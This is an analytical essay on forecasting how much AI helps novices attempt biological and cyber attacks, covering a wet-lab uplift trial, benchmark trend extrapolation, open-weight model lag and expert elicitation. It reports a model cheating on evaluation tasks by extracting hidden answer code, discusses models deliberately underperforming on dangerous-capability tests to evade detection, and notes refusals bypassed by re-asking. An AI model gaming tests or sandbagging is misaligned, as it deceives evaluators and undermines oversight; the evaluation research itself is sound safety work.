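Among all 153 participants, none of the differences between the groups on the core and extension tasks was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest, and AI users reached that goal about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80 percent of AI users and 62.5 percent of the control group succeeded at growing cells, a statistically significant difference. This is suggestive, but people who keep attending are no longer a random sample. The researchers also tested four individual tasks without correcting for the increased chance that a result would appear significant by luck.

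*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial's report, breaks the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who completed the step was larger with AI than without it. The researchers conclude that AI helped people get started and get further, even if it did not help them finish. That seems right, but 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody reaches the fourth step of a task without passing the third. A group that starts a task in larger numbers will therefore tend to stay ahead at every later step. The researchers account for this with a statistical model of how far each person got. They estimate an 81 to 96 percent probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

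Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. AI users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent of them never uploaded a picture of their work, and heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. In the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, trial co-author Joe Torres said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong."

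### What the null result rules out

Nine successes are too few to estimate a ratio precisely. The observed risk ratio for the three core tasks was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The designers had expected far more people to finish. Based on pilot work, they assumed success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90 percent statistical power. The control group's actual rate was about a third of the assumed rate.

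Redoing the calculation with the actual rate shows how large an effect the trial could reliably detect. As a rule, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference that is 2.8 times its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance). For two groups of 76 people with success rates of 0.066 and p, the standard error is

√[(0.066 × 0.934 + p × (1 − p)) ÷ 76].

If p is 0.22, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points, and the 15.4-point difference between the groups is 2.8 standard errors. AI would therefore have had to more than triple the success rate, from 6.6 percent to about 22 percent, for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. The trial's report gives a power of about 36 percent for a doubling of the odds of success and 73 percent for a tripling. By the same rule, detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would take about 320 people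 per group, more than four times as many as Active Site had.

The trial rules out a very large effect under these conditions. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 2 to 13 percent. That is far below the designers' 40 percent, and below the median forecast of 27 percent in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues. So in mid-2025, eight weeks with the best available models did not make even a quarter of untrained people capable of the core tasks.

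A doubling remains possible, and it would double the expected number of successful attacks if the number of attempts stayed the same.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. These are probably the trial's most useful numbers, but they depend on the assumption that AI's effect on the easier tasks, where many people succeeded, is evidence of its effect on the harder ones. AI users did slightly worse on the DNA task, which is a reason to be careful with that assumption.

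A harder task can make uplift easier to detect. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing one that hardly anyone can complete unaided. If nobody in Active Site's control group had completed the core tasks, five successes among the AI users would have been statistically significant. Because five people in the control group did complete them, the AI group would have needed 13. But if nobody succeeds with AI either, the researchers learn little except that the task was too hard.

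The results also cast doubt on the common forecasting shortcut of multiplying the success rates of separate steps. Participants had to grow cells before they could attempt to produce the virus. If success at producing the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, about 2 percent of the control group would have completed all three core tasks (12 percent of 18 percent), but 6.6 percent did. Among AI users, the expected rate was about 3 percent and the actual rate was 5.2 percent. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the same few capable people tended to succeed at all the tasks. If so, a forecast that treats the steps as independent would underestimate how often someone completes them all.

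Other features of the trial limit how far the result applies to a real attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the stages into one project, which made the work easier than it would be for someone working alone. But participants had only 156 hours, and a determined person could take much longer. These differences would change the success rates in both groups, and nobody knows whether the ratio between the two rates would rise or fall.

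### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The results of the DNA task differed greatly from what the designers had expected. They had assumed that AI would raise the success rate from 58.5 to 85.5 percent, a larger gain than on any other core task. Part of the task needs no manual skill, because participants first have to work out at a computer which pieces of DNA to join and how.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of RAND and SecureBio, examined the AI users' conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out what went wrong. In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 AI users had requested materials for the task, and 56 of those had requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21 percent) succeeded at the hands-on step of producing the correct DNA, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

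But many of those 56 people had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and 4 others used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 people had made a choice that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step was as high as 41 percent. More people failed because of a bad choice at the computer (31) than because of a problem at the bench after a good choice (17).

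The 41 percent is an upper estimate for novices in general. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose badly might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose well may also have been more careful or more able. Counting only each person's last attempt could also raise the figure, because someone who started with the right pieces, failed through clumsiness and then switched to the wrong ones would count as having chosen badly.

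As a rough estimate, if better advice had led all 60 people to a workable choice and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 AI users (32 percent) would have assembled the DNA, compared with 18 percent of the control group. The effect on the trial's main result would have been smaller. Only about 14 AI users produced the virus, so even perfect advice about DNA could not have raised the share of AI users who completed all three core tasks above 18 percent.

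Rodriguez and colleagues then looked at how models from 2026 responded to the same problems. The newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants in 2025. They also handled the poorly written questions that novices tend to ask much better. The researchers expect a future trial with newer models could find greater uplift.

This is good evidence that one cause of failure, wrong answers from the model, has become less common. It is weaker evidence about how many people would now succeed, because nobody has to carry out the advice when a researcher tests a model on old questions. Still, anyone who used the 2025 result to argue that AI cannot help novices in a laboratory now has to explain why the result would hold with far fewer wrong answers.

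### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some people read the 2025 result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, since an AI model can explain a technique but cannot give anyone practiced hands. Nine days before the reanalysis appeared, SecureBio published a long argument against relying on that protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, say that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They arrange them by how long a beginner needs to learn them:

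| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as handling liquids and keeping samples sterile | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

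Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are a barrier, but they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the skills near the top, which many people acquire. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology. Instructions for many techniques are easy to find, and many procedures still work when a beginner makes some mistakes.

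The figures on degrees show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers, and a lone attacker would not. The control groups are better evidence because their participants had little or no instruction. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people without AI learned within eight weeks to keep human cells alive and growing. According to the trial's report, this task was expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. The control groups in the two pilots also did well, although the one at Los Alamos had some help.

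On the other side, Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says in the Hindustan Times article that producing a deadly agent is far harder than a description of it suggests. The article adds that textbooks alone cannot teach someone to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time. The Active Site results partly support this view. Only 12 to 18 percent of participants produced even a harmless virus that is generally considered easier to make than influenza. On the DNA task, 17 of the 29 people who had made a workable choice still failed.

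The two sides agree on more than the title of the SecureBio article implies. Both accept that beginners can learn routine techniques and that expert judgment takes years to develop. They disagree about whether a dangerous project would need that judgment. Public trials cannot settle this directly, because they use harmless stand-ins and someone has to decide how closely a stand-in resembles the real thing. But the trials are evidence against the strongest version of the tacit knowledge argument, in which an untaught beginner can accomplish almost nothing at a laboratory bench.

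Another disagreement is whether AI can supply the judgment that a beginner lacks. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested this with 20 decisions taken from the records of real laboratories. (It is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench.) AI agents received the evidence available at the time and had to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely picked the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it. An expert could provide that hint and a novice usually could not, which suggests that people with training still get more from these models. The scores may be somewhat harsh, because the criteria reflect what each laboratory decided and another choice could have been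 reasonable. The decisions also came from drug discovery and genomics research, which demands more judgment than repeating an established procedure.

Professional scientists seem to face a similar limit. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

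Automation might let people avoid some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then carried out a routine DNA assembly. The model's first drafts often contained errors that stopped the program from running, but it fixed them once it saw the error messages. All three experiments worked, though a sample this small is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37 percent. A person would also need access to a robot and have to prepare the materials for it. If such equipment becomes common, trials in which participants do everything by hand will be less informative about what a novice could achieve.

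### Why the results arrive late

The last session of the Active Site trial took place in August 2025. The report came out in February 2026 and the reanalysis in November 2026, more than a year after the trial ended. By contrast, METR says that developers typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. Better organization could shorten the preparation and analysis, but it cannot do much to speed up the laboratory work, because cells need days to grow and beginners need time to fail and try again.

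A trial's result therefore describes models that developers have already replaced. But the control group's success rate should change little from year to year as long as the tasks and participants stay similar, so the 6.6 percent remains a useful baseline for forecasts about newer models. METR points out that before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how many novices would succeed unaided.

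Under METR's proposal for trials about every six months, developers would keep running benchmarks on every new model between trials. Each trial would show whether higher scores still went with more help to real people. If scores and human performance rose together, a developer could use the next model's scores to roughly estimate its uplift. If scores rose but human performance did not, the developer would know to trust that benchmark less. METR also suggests that when decision-makers need constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial and recruit new participants as new models come out. Adding a model to an existing trial is fairly cheap because most of the costs are fixed.

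This plan would work better with larger trials than the first one. If the success rate with AI doubled from 7 to 14 percent between two trials with about 76 AI users each, the researchers would probably miss the change. Two trials a year would also yield only four results in two years, which is not many for checking how a benchmark relates to uplift. Scoring each step separately would help researchers detect smaller changes, because more people get through the early steps.

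Romero-Severson and colleagues propose linking the two methods more closely. Researchers would run one or more large trials, identify exactly where AI helped or misled people, and turn those moments into a benchmark for testing any new model. The reanalysis of the Active Site conversations comes close to this and is a cheap way to keep learning from an expensive trial, although the recorded questions will slowly become less typical as people change how they use AI.

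Outside biology, researchers have tried a faster design. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a piece of AI training software run faster. The researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Like Reflection's trial of Beam, this measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, not uplift over working without AI. A series of such comparisons could update an older uplift estimate one model at a time, but errors would accumulate, and researchers would still occasionally need a control group without AI to correct them.

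## Projecting capability from test scores

Benchmark scores are available much sooner than trial results, and a forecaster can extend the trend in scores across successive models to a future date. This projects what models will be able to do alone. Forecasting uplift also requires estimating how much those capabilities will help people, for which there is much less evidence.

### The procedure

A forecaster first chooses a benchmark that tests something people get stuck on. Troubleshooting a failed experiment is a better test than recalling facts, which anyone can look up, and a long attack on a simulated network is better than a single hacking puzzle. The forecaster then scores successive models on the same tasks, with the same tools, computing budget and treatment of refusals, and fits a curve to the scores. The fit usually includes only models that led the field when they came out, as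 in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Finally, the forecaster extends the curve to the target date and states a range, which should allow for errors in the scores and for doubt about the curve.

A percentage score cannot pass 100, so the usual fit is an S-shaped curve, which flattens near the top. This is equivalent to fitting a straight line to the log-odds of the score, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). If the leading model's score rises from 30 to 60 percent in a year, its log-odds rise by about 1.25, from −0.85 to 0.41. The same gain in log-odds would bring the score to 84 percent in the second year and 95 percent in the third. A straight line through the raw scores would give 90 percent and then 120. The real ceiling may be below 100, however. If the answer key is wrong on one question in ten, even a perfect model will score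 only about 90 percent.

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a stated success rate. It has no upper limit, so forecasters fit exponential growth to it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the best-known version. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and runs a model on each task six times. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success. In simplified form, the chance on a task that takes a person T hours is

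p = 1 ÷ (1 + (T ÷ H)^k),

where H is the 50 percent time horizon and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of H and the 99 percent horizon is 1/99 of it. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would then be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes. An attacker who can cheaply retry may care about the longer figure, and one who gets a single chance about the shorter.

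The projection itself is

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d),

where H0 is the horizon today, t is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time. Over 18 months, a doubling time of 7 months multiplies the horizon by about 6 (2^(18/7)), and one of 4 months multiplies it by about 23 (2^(18/4)).

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Eighteen months later, in August 2027, the projected horizon would be about 71 hours at the slower growth rate and 272 hours at the faster one. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. This 13-fold uncertainty about the starting point is larger than the fourfold difference between the two projections. Pairing the low start with slow growth and the high start with fast growth gives a range from 30 to about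 1,500 hours, or 50-fold. The starting point and growth rate are unlikely to both be at the same extreme. If they are independent and each range has the same confidence level, the combined range is still about 18-fold.

### Where the main series stand

The table gives four of the most useful series for biology and cyber attacks. The 2026 virology score comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and AISI built both cyber tests.

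| Series | Human comparison | Earlier result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts average 22% | o3 outscored 94% of virologists (early 2025) | About 54% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| AISI's expert-level hacking tasks | Typically need ten or more years' experience | No model completed one before April 2025 | 73% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network, 32 steps | About 20 hours for an expert | 1.7 steps on average (GPT-4o, August 2024) | All 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts (Claude Mythos Preview) |
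| METR's 50% time horizon | Built into the measure | About 4 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |

Models' scores on the virology test can still rise. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that most public multiple-choice tests related to biological weapons saturated quickly, but names this one as an exception. However, 54 percent is already more than twice the experts' average, so human results don't show what a score of 70 percent would mean. AISI's own biology questions have the same limitation. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent on them, and models were scoring far higher by December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In chemistry, the experts scored 48 percent, and models were approaching that score.

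Extrapolating from a smooth curve can be misleading, as AISI's tests on a simulated network show. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), the average number of attack steps completed rose from 1.7 in August 2024 to 9.8 in February 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches all 32 steps after about four more years, and an exponential curve after about one. Claude Mythos Preview completed them all within a few months. The larger budget in later tests, up to 100 million tokens, explains part of this. Steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that gets past one hard step may then complete several easy ones. The network had no active defenders, and each attempt began after the attacker had gained access.

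AISI also measures cyber time horizons at 80 percent reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that they were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a separate analysis, gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for models released since 2024.

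METR's doubling time depends heavily on the start date of the series. After METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. Over 18 months, these rates multiply the horizon by about 7, 18 and 73. The revision alone shortened the doubling time measured from 2023 from 165 to 131 days, which raised the 18-month projection from about 10-fold to 18-fold.

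Some of the apparent speed-up may come from the time-horizon scale itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are barely easier for AI than tasks taking 30. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 2 minutes to 30. Leading models crossed much of that range in 2023 and 2024, so trends fitted from those years onward could exaggerate how fast models were improving. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, which gives more reason to trust growth measured there.

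Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people appear to affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in these estimates and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. But if the estimates were all off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A forecast of when models will reach a given horizon would then be off by about five months if the doubling time is four months, and eight months if it is seven.

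In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more fundamentally that the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the series. That conclusion is too strong for cyber attacks, where a computer can check many of the steps and AISI found similar growth with its own tasks. The objection is stronger against using the series for biology, since none of METR's tasks involve a laboratory.

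### How projections fail

When a test saturates, percentage scores can look like a slowdown because the leading models bunch together just below the ceiling, although their real ability may still be climbing. On a time-horizon scale, the upper error bar becomes too wide to mean anything, because estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires failures. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. AISI has six tasks of eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt.

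Adding harder tasks makes the estimates less uncertain, but calibrating those tasks takes a lot of work. METR more than doubled its supply of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, and the upper limit of its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and estimated how long the others would take. Researchers also have to run older models on the new tasks to keep the series comparable, and some of those models are no longer available. METR could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models.

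In November 2026, METR published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models remained weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

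A score that keeps rising when researchers give the same model more computing power or better tools is a sign of under-testing. On AISI's simulated network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off, and required no special skill from the operator. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a larger effect for GPT-5.3 Codex, whose 50 percent horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it retried its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. The 10.5-hour figure is probably too high, because retrying only the failed tasks would raise the score even with the same budget.

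AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task because, without a limit, models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. With the same limit, models can be compared on equal terms, but AISI also finds that recent models benefit most from larger budgets. The tests therefore underestimate newer models more than older ones, so the series will understate the growth rate of capability as well as its level. One remedy is to publish two series, one at a fixed budget to show the trend and one at the largest budget a serious attacker could afford.

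Refusals also lower scores. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions in two of its biology tests. If a model answers half the questions and gets 60 percent of those right, its raw score is 30 percent, and a forecaster could mistake better safeguards for weaker ability. Scoring only the answered questions avoids this, but the refused ones may be harder or easier than the rest. Testing a helpful-only version of the model gives a cleaner measurement.

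*Leaked questions.* If test questions end up in training data, a model can score well by remembering the answers. It will then do much better on the public test than on private or newly written questions of equal difficulty. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that models anyone can download trailed the leading models by 4 to 6 months on public tests, but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, as would developers tuning their models to well-known tests. The private tests may also cover skills at which open models are weaker, so the gap is only suggestive. Keeping questions private protects against leaks but makes a benchmark harder for outsiders to check.

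When the trend changes, successive results fall outside the projected range on the same side. One outlier could be luck, and even two may not be enough to show a change. AISI left open whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 belong to a new, faster trend, since both came out in the same month and nearly exhausted its tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecast that the leading model's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. That forecast was already above the long-run trend, but it was revised after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February.

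A broader set of tests now provides evidence of faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. Its main estimate, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, gains that would have taken 18 months on the old trend would take nine or ten.

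METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If that is right, the doubling time could keep shrinking. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon grows about 50-fold in 18 months, compared with 23-fold with a constant doubling time. Outsiders cannot fully check the explanation, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR earlier preferred the exponential curve to one that speeds up in this way, but it compared them using models released up to March 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about the period since.

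A model may exploit a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. A result that depends this much on the scoring rule should not go into a trend as a single point.

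GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about the test environment. For a forecaster, the more worrying possibility is that a model recognizes a test of dangerous skills and deliberately does badly, because scores would then look reassuringly flat over time. Signs of this would include a model failing easy tasks while solving harder ones of the same kind, or its score jumping after a change of wording or a little extra training. These signs could also disappear without the problem being solved, since METR warns that if future models misbehave less visibly, they may only have learned to avoid detection.

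### From a model's score to people's success

The Active Site trial showed that a model can score highly without helping its users succeed more often. To estimate uplift from a projected score, a forecaster needs a second curve that relates the model's score to its users' success rate.

Repeated trials of the kind METR proposes would supply points on that curve if they used the same tasks with models of different ability. Suppose, hypothetically, that three models score 30, 45 and 60 percent on a benchmark, and that people using them complete a laboratory task 5, 8 and 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the control group in every trial. The log-odds of success then rise by about 0.56 for every 15 points on the benchmark. Extending this trend to a future model that scores 75 percent gives a success rate of about 22 percent, or uplift of 17 percentage points. This estimate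 would be rough, because with 100 people per group, each measured success rate is uncertain by four to seven points in either direction.

So far, the only large laboratory trial provides a single point on this curve, which is not enough to estimate its slope. Anthropic's written planning trials come closer because users of successive models did a similar task, but the groups were small and the conditions varied. Written trials are quick enough that a developer could repeat one with old and new models side by side, using the same recruits, graders and time limit. Laboratory trials would then be needed only to measure how much of the gain carries over to physical work.

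Uplift may also level off while benchmark scores keep rising. A benchmark of troubleshooting questions measures one obstacle, and once advice is good enough, people will fail for other reasons, such as clumsiness or a lack of materials. Researchers can test for this by recording why each participant failed. If the share of failures due to bad advice falls toward zero, the benchmark no longer predicts uplift.

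In cybersecurity, a model can carry out much of the attack itself, so a forecaster can project more from test scores without data on users. The missing evidence is mostly about the target. AISI's simulated networks have no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, though AISI is building harder versions with active defenses. METR's results suggest that realism could matter a lot, since the models it tested did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program checked it.

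### How soon anyone can download the same ability

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot enforce safeguards on it. Forecasters therefore ask how long after the leading closed models an open-weight model will reach the same ability. To measure this lag, they find the earliest closed model that scored about the same as a given open-weight model and count the months between the two releases.

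AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on individual hacking tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

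The lag may no longer be shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber tasks, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on a general index of ability in the first part of 2026, compared with about three in October 2025. These estimates use different tests, so the differences between them may not reflect a real trend. A forecaster could reasonably use a range of four to ten months for cyber tasks, with the most weight near the middle.

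GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated company attack in 3 of 10 attempts in spring 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to ten months, counting from April, one would do as well under the same conditions between August 2026 and February 2027. AISI cautions that its past measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview made.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. An open-weight model six months behind the leader has a time horizon about 60 percent as long if time horizons double every eight months, but only about 35 percent as long if they double every four months. In both cases, defenders have only six months before attackers can download a model as capable as today's leader.

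The lag depends on business decisions as well as research. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, announced in August 2026 that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If the developer of the best open-weight model stopped publishing weights, the lag would jump to that of the next-best open-weight developer. When closed developers keep their strongest models private, the measured lag understates how far behind open-weight models are.

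Safeguards add little to the lag. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Cost is not much of a barrier either. A full-length attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. At these prices, an attacker could make up for some of a model's unreliability by trying many times.

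AISI says its findings on cyber tasks do not carry over to other abilities. For biology, a forecaster could start from the general lag of about four months and widen the range. Testing each leading open-weight model on private virology questions when it is released would give a better estimate, because the results would show how far behind these models are and whether public scores overstate their ability.

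## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

Trials and benchmarks cannot measure some of the quantities a forecast needs, such as how many people will attempt a biological attack in 2028, or how much a given rise in novices' success would add to the chance of an epidemic. Researchers estimate these quantities through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says that a formula for calculating risk directly from a model's abilities would be preferable, but that the links between the two are too complex. It therefore relies on experts, as the nuclear power industry does. The experts estimate each quantity at a few levels of AI capability so that researchers can interpolate between them.

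### Delphi and IDEA

RAND developed the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes how it usually works. Each expert reads a briefing on the problem and the evidence, then independently writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator circulates an anonymized summary of where the experts agree, where they disagree, and the outliers' reasons. The experts then revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle or the planned number of rounds is complete.

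The newer IDEA protocol is named after its four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Participants research the question on their own and privately submit an estimate. The facilitator shows the group all the estimates, without names, and the participants discuss them directly. They compare evidence, argue for higher and lower values, and check whether they understood the question the same way. They do not have to agree, and each person then privately submits a second estimate. The facilitator combines these mathematically, usually by averaging them.

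When the answer is a quantity, such as the share of novices who will finish a laboratory task, participants give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. The extremes come first to reduce overconfidence. Because people choose different confidence levels, the facilitator converts the ranges to a common confidence level. Suppose someone's best guess is 12 percent, and they are 60 percent confident that the truth lies between 5 and 30 percent. To get an 80 percent range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/60, which gives about 3 to 36 percent.

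The two procedures differ mainly in how participants learn from each other. In a Delphi study they see only the facilitator's summary, so nobody can defer to the most senior participant, but a poor summary can leave out an argument that would have changed people's minds. In an IDEA group they can question each other, which exposes misunderstandings sooner but gives confident talkers more influence. The private second estimate limits that influence. If Delphi rounds continue until the answers settle, people may move toward the group simply to finish.

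Biosecurity is hard to discuss safely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organizers kept the questions about biological catastrophe and extinction out of the debates because they feared that written arguments could contain dangerous information. Participants answered those questions in separate surveys without giving reasons.

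Consulting experts can also be slow and expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took multiple years. A developer with a few weeks between training a model and releasing it cannot wait that long. Researchers can prepare by asking experts early for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume a stated event has happened. If experts have already estimated the risk of an epidemic if an AI passes a certain test, a developer could in principle look up their estimate on the day a model passes.

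### Whom to ask, and what to ask them

Specialists know the subject. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, have more practice at turning evidence into probabilities. The two groups in the 2022 tournament gave these median forecasts for the period to 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Biological-risk experts |
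|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters and experts nearly agreed about natural catastrophes, where there is some history to go on, but their estimates of the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen, which has no precedent, differed a hundredfold. Williams is unsure which group to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved soon. Only seven biological-risk experts completed the final survey, and of the 14 who started, eight were graduate students. The organizers had also recruited partly from among people who study existential risk.

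Survey results can depend heavily on who is recruited. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average probability of 50.5 percent that AI would cause human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. AI researchers who were asked nearly the same question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 percent. Some of the gap may come from differences in wording and format, or from the more than two years between the surveys, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably also more worried than most.

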